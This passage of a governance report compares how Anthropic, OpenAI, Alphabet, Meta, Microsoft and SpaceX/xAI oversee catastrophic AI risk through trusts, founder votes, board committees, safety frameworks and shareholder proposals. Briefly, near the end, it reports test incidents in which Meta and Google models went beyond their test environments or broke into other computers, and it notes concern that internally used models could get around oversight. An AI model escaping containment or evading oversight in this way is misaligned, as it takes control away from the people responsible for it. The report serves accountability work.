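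In thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The shares carry votes on only a few matters and expire at the same time as the founders' share, so overruling the trust may be one of their main purposes.

The arrangement resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic has put a similar power into its stock, to be used through a formal vote. A vote is more orderly than a threat of mass resignation, and trustees who know the rule can plan for it. But the people who can overrule the trust are the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. The link to charity helps a little, because employees who have pledged stock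 gain less personally from a higher share price, though the charities still receive more if the price rises.

The founders' advantage ends when the Class F share lapses. The Class E shares lapse too, and the trust becomes the most powerful party in the company. thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI. If so, the founders would be in charge during the period the trust was designed for.

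In the later period, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. An investor who wanted new directors could replace only some of them each year. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct. If Anthropic applied that rule to the directors the trust elects, it would weaken the trustees when they became most important. Anthropic has also provided that if the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

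### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Because the trust elected both, the founders did not choose the directors who oversee safety. Neither director works for the company, so they would also fit the usual meaning of "independent" in the White House Accord.

Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell has a background in AI safety research. Narasimhan trained as a physician and runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators accept its trial evidence, so he has plenty of experience with valuable products that have to wait for data. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors before he went into government, which is good preparation for reading an auditor's report. Under the method MSCI used to count climate experts, probably neither would count as an AI safety expert. By contrast, the two AI researchers on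 OpenAI's committee could notice a weak test result without help.

Two people with little technical background depend heavily on whoever briefs them, and Narasimhan also has a full-time job running a large company. A committee like this can work well if it has its own advisers and hears directly from the people who test the models, and poorly if its only information is a presentation by the executives who want to launch.

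The committee's charter determines which of these it is, and whether the committee approves releases or only reviews them. SEC rules require a listed company to disclose whether the charters of its audit, pay and nominating committees are on its website, but the rules don't cover a safety committee's charter. The Standard's article describes the governance arrangements in the filing at some length and names the committee's members, but it mentions no power to stop a release, which would have been newsworthy. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the committee most likely supervises and advises while managers decide.

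The filing also shows that "independent" can mean different things under different rules. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. An independent trust's control of the board is therefore the legal reason a company executive can help choose directors. Her role has limited effect if the trustees decide for themselves who fills the seats they elect.

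### Roles under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's managers work under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for models that could cause catastrophic harm, which it first published in 2023. The October 2024 version, which stayed in force with small changes until early 2026, assigned roles more clearly than most climate reports do.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff whose job is to see that the policy works, decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, whether its safeguards were good enough, and whether training and deployment could go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that posed a material risk.

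Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the board and the trust received information early enough to object, but managers did not have to wait for an answer before proceeding. At OpenAI, a launch has to wait until the committee responds. Anthropic's reporting requirement covered training as well as release, so a director who read the reports would have learned about a dangerous model before customers could use it.

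Both of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers have been co-founders. Sam McCandlish held the job first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both belong to Founder LLC, as does Dario Amodei, so two of the seven people who now control three board seats made the decisions that the board was supposed to supervise. A founder with a large stake and a long record of concern about AI may be an excellent choice for the job, but he is not the check on another founder that an outsider would be.

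In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The rewrite therefore required the board's approval and consultation with the trust, but the trustees had no vote on it.

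Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports a new promise that Amodei made in a message on the day of the share listing. He wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, taking as long as it needs to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

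Amodei's promise is compatible with thezvi's reading of the S-1, in which Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only together with the rest of the industry. A company can hold back a model it considers unsafe and still refuse to slow down merely because the whole field is moving fast. But the promise depends on whose confidence is required, and if the old roles survived the rewrite, Amodei's confidence counts most. His promise would mean more if the safety and risk committee also had to be confident before a release.

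### What the filing added

Before October 2026, outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's governance from a 2023 blog post, occasional announcements and the certificate of incorporation. The news about founder votes came from anonymous sources. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve the plan.

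| Question | Public before the filing | Added by the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most of the board? | The trust | What happens if the trust's share passes to someone else |
| How much power do the founders have? | Reports from unnamed sources | 50.1% on general matters, how the founders direct it and when it ends |
| Who can overrule the trustees? | Stockholder supermajorities of unpublished size | Founders and employees together, in thezvi's reading |
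| Must managers stay off the nominating committee? | The question did not arise at a private company | No, because Anthropic is a "controlled company" |
| What is at stake commercially? | Partial press reports | Purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion |

The last row comes from the financial part of the filing, but it is useful for judging a safety committee. The Tech Portal reports that almost all of the commitments are for computing power and infrastructure, and that $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. It could pay a year of those commitments without earning anything, so delaying one model by a few months would not threaten the company. A long halt could, because Anthropic can meet the full $895 billion only if its revenue keeps growing. A director who knows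 these figures can tell when a manager exaggerates the cost of a delay.

The sale also gave outsiders two legal rights that depend on owning stock. The first is the right to inspect company records, which Jack Marchand used at Blue Bell. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, but it still covers the minutes of the board and its committees. Anyone who buys a few shares can now ask for the safety and risk committee's minutes, though the company can contest the request and insist on confidentiality.

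The second right comes from Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance these, and at a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or roughly 24,000 shares, which a charity or a wealthy individual could afford. They would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, but a lawsuit could force the company to disclose some of the directors' reasoning.

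### The case for the design and against it

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The trust would supply that accountability at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic. A director chosen by people who hold no shares has less reason to put the share price first.

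The argument for the founders' share is newer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus, which describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that the company might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its purpose. Founders who can't be outvoted can make such decisions without worrying about an activist campaign like Engine No. 1's at ExxonMobil.

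The trust already provides much of this protection, which weakens the argument. Investors can elect at most three of the seven directors, so they cannot take over the board even if they are angry about a delayed model. The founders' share adds control over those three seats and over votes on matters such as mergers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, and that the interests of the trust, the LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders.

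The share also gives the founders a counterweight to the trustees, which may be the more important reason for it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that the founders did not want their company to fall apart. She thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen at Anthropic. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei today, it would face six other founders who hold a majority of the general votes and who, together with the employees, could overrule the trust that elected most of the directors.

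Investors have little reason to assume that founder control will cost them money. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders with an unusually promising company can demand them more easily. Share prices also don't measure whether the founders' decisions were safe.

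The critics have a point about how much the plan has changed. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described it as remarkable that the founders were "ceding control of their corporate board to a team of experts". The trust did get its board majority on paper. Three years later, the founders also have a majority of the general votes, which they did not have when they made the plan.

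thezvi's other criticism is that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields from which it wants its trustees to come, yet none of the four made a career in it. Paul Christiano did, and he was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

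A defender could reply that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which calls for judgement about people. Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of running a powerful institution in a crisis. But the trustees also have to recognise when a safety dispute is serious enough to justify replacing directors, and that would take the expertise to interpret test results and risk assessments. The trust's fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed, and appointing an AI safety researcher to it would address much of this criticism.

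Anthropic will have to describe some of this again in its first proxy statement as a listed company, probably in 2027. The SEC's rule on risk oversight does not require it to include the safety and risk committee's charter, which would show whether the committee has any power over a release.

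## AI oversight at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft have published proxy statements for years, while Anthropic has yet to publish one. The three companies' boards oversee frontier AI along with much larger businesses, such as Google's advertising. xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to SpaceX, whose directors also oversee rockets, satellites and the social network X.

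### Alphabet's committees

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), published in April, includes a table of risk oversight responsibilities. The full board oversees business strategy, "product innovation" and data privacy, among others. The Audit Committee oversees financial matters and infrastructure, and the Risk and Compliance Committee oversees "principal legal, policy, reputational, and operational risks". The table does not mention AI, and the SEC's proxy rule, which covers risk in general, does not require it to. Alphabet's *Audit Committee* and *Risk and Compliance Committee* charters, both dated October 2025, mention neither AI nor climate.

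Alphabet's board explained who oversees AI almost sixty pages after the table, in its reply to a stockholder proposal from SHARE, a Canadian group that represents pension funds and other investors. It wrote that the full board is ultimately responsible. The Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed", the Audit Committee covers infrastructure, and the compensation committee covers AI talent. According to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), this was the first time Alphabet had explained the arrangement since it reorganised its committees.

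The words "as needed" may leave the Risk and Compliance Committee with no standing duty to examine AI. Under its charter, the committee is not responsible for risks that the board oversees directly, and the board says it oversees AI directly. The board defends its broad categories by saying that they let committees be "nimble and flexible". That is a fair argument at a company where AI affects privacy, competition and child safety at once, but it is hard to show that a committee neglected a duty that is not in writing.

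Alphabet's Audit Committee and its Risk and Compliance Committee have the same three members: Roger Ferguson, who chairs both, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, wrote that the new Risk and Compliance Committee provides "specialized focus", but its members have the same backgrounds as before and no more time. Washington is also a senior executive at Salesforce and chairs Alphabet's compensation committee. In 2025 the Audit Committee met thirteen times, and the Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October, met once. The new committee's charter requires at least four meetings a year.

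In the same reply, the board pointed to its "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". Hennessy is a computer scientist with a Turing Award, and Frances Arnold is a professor of chemical engineering. Both sit on the nominating committee. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, make up an Executive Committee that held no meetings in 2025. The directors best qualified on AI can speak at full board meetings, but they do not sit on the risk committee, which could examine a problem in detail.

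Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee has broad powers, but its charter does not include AI. The committee can investigate any matter, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk may contact it directly at any time. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it has no power to approve or stop a model release. All three members are independent under Nasdaq rules, so Alphabet could use the committee to meet the White House Accord by adding AI to the charter.

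The committee came out of a lawsuit in which stockholders accused Alphabet's directors of allowing anticompetitive behaviour. SHARE reports that the company settled in 2025 by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to split risk oversight between two committees. The Caremark settlement, almost thirty years earlier, had also produced a board committee.

### Meta's and Microsoft's committees

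Meta also reorganised its committees in 2025, creating an audit and privacy committee and a risk and strategy committee (Meta, 2026). The audit and privacy committee oversees accounting, the privacy programme, and product and regulatory compliance. When a stockholder proposed a report on the data Meta uses for AI, the board cited this committee in response, according to a summary by the governance data firm Boardroom Alpha.

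Meta also wrote that its full board would "remain focused" on several subjects, including "the development of frontier models". This is more specific than anything in Alphabet's table of risks. However, Meta listed frontier models next to infrastructure spending and strategic transactions, which suggests that the directors discuss them mainly as an investment and may spend little time on whether they are dangerous.

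SHARE cites Meta as a company whose committee charter covers generative AI. The charter it links to dates from May 2024, before the reorganisation, so it does not show what the current committees must do.

Microsoft is the only one of the four companies that assigns climate and AI to the same board committee. Its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees "environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility", and SHARE reports that the committee's charter also covers responsible AI. Microsoft's *Board Committees* page names Penny Pritzker as the committee's chair and links to the charter, so an investor can find the responsible director and the written mandate much more easily than at Alphabet.

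The choice of committee also indicates how Microsoft has tended to classify the subject. Its 2024 *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* listed the company's first Responsible AI Transparency Report among its reports on "important environmental and social matters". A committee that handles philanthropy, public policy and carbon may be good at questions about fairness or government use of AI. It is less clearly suited to discussing whether a model can write working malware, a question closer to the work of a risk or cybersecurity committee.

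### Who reviews models below the board

The companies' safety frameworks leave reviews and release decisions to managers. The versions from 2025 differ mainly in how precisely they identify those managers.

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published a version of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. When a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous capability, a corporate governance body has to approve the response plan. The framework lists Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council. The framework does not specify which council makes the final decision on a particular model, or what happens if two councils disagree.

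Alphabet's proxy statement adds that the "various internal committees" overseeing AI risk include members of senior management "and our Board". This would be true even if the only director on them were Pichai, who is also the chief executive. If an outside director attended, Alphabet would gain a lot by naming that person.

Microsoft was more precise about who makes the final decision. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model with high-risk capabilities after receiving a recommendation that must explain why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This specifies a level of seniority, though delegation could lower it considerably.

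Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, assigns the review to senior decision-makers but does not name their positions. Under the framework, Meta stops developing a model if they conclude that it poses a critical risk, and does not release a high-risk model until safeguards reduce the danger. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies on "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers. None of the four frameworks requires the board to approve a release, though directors could still intervene if they were told in time.

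### SpaceX and one man's votes

SpaceX bought xAI shortly before filing to sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Musk held 85.1% of the votes at the time of the filing, through shares that carry extra votes. Investors expected the sale to dilute his share of the votes by too little to matter. SpaceX's preliminary prospectus states that Musk can elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

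The directors cannot easily dismiss Musk either. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter by people who oversee large investment funds, which said that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk controls those shares, so the letter concluded that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. He could also replace SpaceX's directors if a majority of them thought a Grok model was too dangerous to release and he disagreed, because no outside body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation elects them.

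Because one person holds most of the votes, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, as Anthropic is. According to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*, SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees, only an audit committee made up of independent directors. Reuters notes that Meta has the same status but has kept a mostly independent board, so SpaceX could do the same.

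Musk's control of SpaceX has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors, a group that includes many pension funds, wrote to SpaceX in June to object that the Class B shares lose their extra votes only when the holder transfers them. The council wants such rights to lapse seven years after a company lists, unless each class votes to extend them (CII, 2026). Anthropic's founders' share, by contrast, expires when too few founders remain.

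A lawsuit like the one that led Alphabet to create a risk committee would also be harder to bring at SpaceX. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so *Caremark* and *Marchand* do not bind the courts that would judge its directors. Texas also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, for stockholders who sue on the company's behalf, and few investors other than Musk could own that much of a company this size.

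SpaceX's directors also have an unusual commercial interest in a competitor. Axios reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. An industry-wide slowdown in AI training would therefore reduce that income. Because xAI signed the White House Accord, SpaceX should have an independent committee that can review compliance in place by the end of January 2027. Even if the committee's members are formally independent, they will owe their seats to Musk.

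### Climate and AI in the same documents

Alphabet faced a proposal on climate and one on AI oversight at the same annual meeting, and its proxy statement contains the board's reply to each. According to the climate proposal, Alphabet aims to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, but its emissions had risen 51% by 2024. If both figures cover the same emissions, the company would have to cut its 2024 level by two thirds in six years to meet the target.

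| What the replies cover | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who on the board is responsible | No director or committee named | The full board, with three committees |
| Which executive is responsible | None named | "Our senior management" |
| How often the board discusses it | Not stated | "Regularly and extensively" |
| What readers can measure | Annual emissions by type, share of carbon-free energy, targets for 2030 | Test results in model cards, but no overall target |
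| Problems admitted | "Slower-than-needed" deployment of clean energy; rising demand from AI | Risks to privacy, competition, child welfare and human rights, in general terms |

Alphabet's reply to the climate proposal is much stronger on figures, while its reply to the AI proposal is much stronger on governance. This is partly because the climate proposal asked how Alphabet would meet its targets and the AI proposal asked who on the board was in charge. Companies also agreed decades ago on how to count a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a reader can see that Alphabet is moving away from its climate target without knowing anything about its board. There is no agreed measure of how much danger a company's AI creates, so outsiders have to rely more on descriptions of who oversees it.

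Microsoft's statements on oversight of sustainability and AI are closer in style, as one would expect when one committee handles both. Microsoft says that in its environmental and social work, the committee "works with management to review our policies, programs, and performance". The description doesn't mention any power to approve anything or give the number of meetings. Microsoft's October 2025 proxy statement refers readers to separate reports on sustainability and responsible AI, much as voestalpine's TCFD index referred them to a questionnaire.

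### What stockholders proposed

Investors have asked AI developers about board oversight since at least 2024. That year Trillium, a fund manager, asked Alphabet to add AI to the audit committee's charter, and its proposal received about 7% of the vote. A similar 2026 proposal from SHARE, on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, asked for formal oversight of AI-related risks to human rights and for the committee to discuss significant AI matters with the full board.

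SHARE made two main arguments. The first was that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its audit committee's charter in October 2025, five years after adding them, while spending far more on AI. The second was that Alphabet had dropped a commitment in its AI principles not to pursue certain harmful technologies, including weapons and surveillance, and that investors could not tell whether the directors had known. The second argument is stronger because it concerns a particular decision. Alphabet's reply did not address that argument.

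SHARE also cited the voting adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI oversight to a particular committee. In the same work, almost half of the American investors surveyed wanted companies to write AI oversight into a charter or similar document.

The proposal nevertheless won only 3.73% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells data from SEC filings. Most other AI proposals asked for a report, not a change to the board. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft how they oversee the data they use to train AI. Its Microsoft proposal, *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025), warns that developers may draw on personal information, copyrighted work and customers' confidential data. An earlier proposal asking Alphabet for an independent human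 rights assessment of its AI-driven advertising won 14.29%, according to PRI, an international investor network.

The boards' replies typically describe existing oversight, list existing reports and call the new request duplicative. A proposal can still prompt disclosure even if it loses by 96 to 4, and the board's reply is sometimes the most informative passage on the subject. Alphabet, for example, explained which committees handle AI only because SHARE had asked.

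### What founder control does to the votes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes. Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of all votes, so a proposal they both oppose fails even if every other stockholder supports it.

We can estimate how the other stockholders voted by assuming that holders voted every Class B share with the board. Investors cast about 12,370 million votes on SHARE's proposal, including abstentions, and 461 million were in favour. Subtracting the 8,358 million Class B votes leaves 4,012 million, of which 461 million is 11.5%. This is the highest support that outside investors could have shown, although the blog post calls the method conservative. The true figure is lower if some Class B holders voted for the proposal or did not vote.

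The same calculation works for Meta with the votes and the number of Class B shares from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The table shows the results for both companies' 2026 meetings.

| Proposal | Alphabet, official | Alphabet, without Class B | Meta, official | Meta, without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in a committee charter | 3.7% | 11.5% | Not proposed | Not proposed |
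| Report on AI data oversight | 12.2% | 37.6% | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | Not proposed | Not proposed |
| Data protection review of AI chatbots | Not proposed | Not proposed | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Report on climate commitments | 7.3% | 22.6% | 6.9% | 22.2% |
| Ending unequal voting rights | 31.1% | 95.9% | 26.4% | 84.9% |

Founder control changed the result of the votes on voting rights at both companies. SHARE's proposal would have failed without it, since most outside investors also voted against the proposal. This is hard to reconcile with the Glass Lewis survey, but the proposal named the Audit Committee just months after Alphabet had set up a separate committee for risk, so investors who wanted a committee charter to cover AI could reasonably have thought the Audit Committee's was the wrong one.

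The AI data proposal did much better among outside investors. At Microsoft, where every share has one vote, a similar proposal won roughly a third of the vote in 2024. That is close to the estimates for Alphabet and Meta, which is some evidence that the method works.

A founder's votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the SEC's current rules, a company may leave out a proposal for up to three years if it won less than 5% in the first vote on the subject, 15% in the second, or 25% in any later vote. These percentages include the founders' votes. Alphabet's AI data proposal won 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, so the company can probably exclude it in 2027, although perhaps more than a third of outside votes supported it. The blog post concludes that the proposal can return in 2027, but it applies the 15% threshold to the third vote instead of the second.

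Some investors vote against directors at companies that hide their emissions, but this tactic is no stronger at Alphabet or Meta. Hennessy, an independent director who chairs Alphabet's nominating committee, won re-election with 85% of the vote. Without Class B shares, his support was perhaps as low as 54%, the weakest of Alphabet's ten directors. At a company with equal votes, a result like that would probably have led the board to talk to its investors. Meta's investors cannot get an official count by share class, because a proposal that Meta publish one failed with 20.1% of the vote. By the same calculation, up to 65% of the outside votes supported it.

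### The test incidents

Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had gone beyond its test environment, and Google has also disclosed an incident during tests of a Gemini model. Alphabet and Meta published their 2026 proxy statements in April, before these disclosures, so neither statement could cover what the directors did about the incidents. The companies' next proxy statements are due in spring 2027.

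The SEC requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems or information. A model that breaks into somebody else's computers during a test may do no harm to its developer's systems, so the developer might have nothing to report. When the rule does apply, the company must describe the incident and its likely effects on the business, but not when the board heard about it.

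Alphabet's description of board oversight therefore covers a period before the Gemini incident, which would have tested that oversight. If its next proxy statement repeats that the board discusses AI "regularly and extensively", investors will not know whether management told the directors about the incident, or whether the Risk and Compliance Committee decided that its help was needed.

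## What answers to the same questions would reveal about AI developers

Most of the climate questions about boards and managers still make sense if "catastrophic risk" replaces "climate risk". California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Any stockholder could send the reworded questions to a listed developer, and Alphabet's reply to SHARE suggests that the developer would answer some of them.

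### Twelve questions for an AI developer

The first nine questions in the table adapt climate questions. The climate standards have no equivalent of the last three.

| | Climate standards | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which body oversees the risk | Which board body oversees catastrophic risk from the company's models? |
| 2 | Written mandates and key decisions | Who can stop a training run, internal use of a model or a release, and who decides if nobody objects? |
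| 3 | How, and how often, the body receives information | How many times did it discuss this risk last year, and what did it receive? |
| 4 | How the board judges its skills | How did the board decide that its members can understand the test results? |
| 5 | Management's role | Which executive assesses the risk, which one decides, and to whom do they report? |
| 6 | Controls and procedures | How do internal auditors and outside assessors reach the board without going through executives? |
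| 7 | Progress towards targets | Which danger thresholds did the board monitor, and which models crossed them? |
| 8 | Trade-offs | When did the board accept a delay or lost revenue for safety, and when did it decline to? |
| 9 | Pay | How much executive pay depends on safety, and on what measure? |
| 10 | None | How often did the board refuse or change management's proposals, and how often did management overrule its safety staff? |
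| 11 | None | How many directors voted against a decision, and how many safety staff formally objected? |
| 12 | None | Which exceptions to its safety policy did the company grant, who approved them and how long did they last? |

The second question needed the most rewriting. A company usually cuts its emissions gradually, but an AI developer makes a few large decisions. A model can do damage during training, while the company's own staff use it, or after release, and OpenAI's worst known incidents of 2026 happened before release. A company that discloses only who approves releases therefore leaves out much of the danger.

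In the twelfth question, an exception is permission to do something that breaks the company's own safety rules, such as launching a model before a promised safeguard is ready. Climate reporting has not needed this question, because companies do not ask permission to miss an emissions target.

### What the six developers have answered

In the next table, "answered" means an outsider could name the person, body or number. "Partly" means the company has published something useful but left out a necessary part. A phrase such as "regular updates" counts as not answered. The marks are based on the companies' main filings, charters and safety frameworks, so a company may have answered elsewhere. Another reader could reasonably mark several answers higher or lower.

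| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Board body | Answered | Answered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not answered |
| 2. Power to stop | Partly | Partly | Not answered | Partly | Partly | Not answered |
| 3. Meetings and information | Not answered | Partly | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| 4. Expertise | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
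| 5. Executives | Answered | Answered | Partly | Answered | Partly | Not answered |
| 6. Route for assessors | Partly | Partly | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| 7. Thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 8. Trade-offs | Partly | Partly | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| 9. Pay | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Partly | Not answered |
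| 10. Overruling | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| 11. Dissent | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Partly | Not answered |
| 12. Exceptions | Not answered | Partly | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |

Only five of the 72 answers are complete, and three of those concern which executives are in charge. At Google, Meta and Microsoft, readers can't tell whether any particular group of directors has a standing duty to examine catastrophic risk, so they don't know whom to hold responsible.

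Developers' answers differ most on who can stop a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI developers, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework allows a model's release to outsiders only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't identify that function. The institute could not tell which internal body could halt a release independently of senior executives, and possibly none can.

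Meta improved its answer in April 2026, when a new framework required the Chief AI Officer to approve releases. Meta says its board oversees compliance but does not say whether directors can block a release. In its 2025 framework, xAI named no decision-maker and argued that a release's expected benefits may outweigh a risk found by a benchmark, so a bad test result may not stop the release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to released models, but only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. Outsiders can't tell whether a model that writes code for OpenAI's researchers went through the same review as one sold to customers.

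Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer kept their decision-making roles in version 3.2 of its policy, also from April 2026. But one clause gives the directors and trustees extra power. If the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already as dangerous plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This report is a regular account of the dangers of Anthropic's models. Readers don't know whether Anthropic has ever used the clause, or who judges whether the argument played a major part. This matters because, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve AI that improves itself, so its managers have a strong reason to point to competitors.

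Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and its directors and trustees receive each one with the decision and internal feedback. This is the best answer on what information the board receives, though it omits the number of meetings. Developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI, so a board committee that meets quarterly has about one meeting per model. Unless the company publishes the meeting dates, outsiders can't tell whether the directors discussed a model before customers used it. Models can also develop too quickly for a fixed schedule. In September an OpenAI representative partly attributed the company's incidents to models developing faster than expected, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

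All six companies only partly answer the questions on expertise and thresholds. They publish directors' biographies but not the standard the board used to judge their expertise, so readers don't know whether anyone checked that the directors could spot a weak test. They publish some danger thresholds or test results but rarely say what the directors saw, which could have been a full report on a worrying model or a single slide.

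Whether assessors can report to the board determines whether directors ever hear from someone the executives do not control. The institute found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's framework requires outside security audits, and its new embedded assessors test models and monitoring, but it is not known whether the assessors can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

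OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for trade-offs but no examples, so readers don't know what either board has given up. Less is known about pay, which matters because an executive whose bonus depends on launch dates earns more by approving a launch. The institute's comparison of five companies' risk governance mentions no link between pay and safety at any of them. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity, which shows that such a link is practical.

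No company answers the question about overruling, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its committee has ever used its power. Microsoft discloses somewhat more about dissent than the others because it publishes yearly statistics on internal complaints, though these cover the whole company. At the other companies, disagreement becomes public when someone leaves. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the company's "culture is broken", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He argued that finding problems after release "guarantees periodic failures". If OpenAI published a count of formal objections, readers could tell whether many others had raised concerns too.

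Anthropic has committed to reviewing temporary changes to its safeguards, and any goals it missed, in its Risk Reports, which partly answers the question about exceptions. xAI says it intends to publish information about whether it follows its framework. Without such information, outsiders cannot tell a strict safety policy from one that managers routinely waive.

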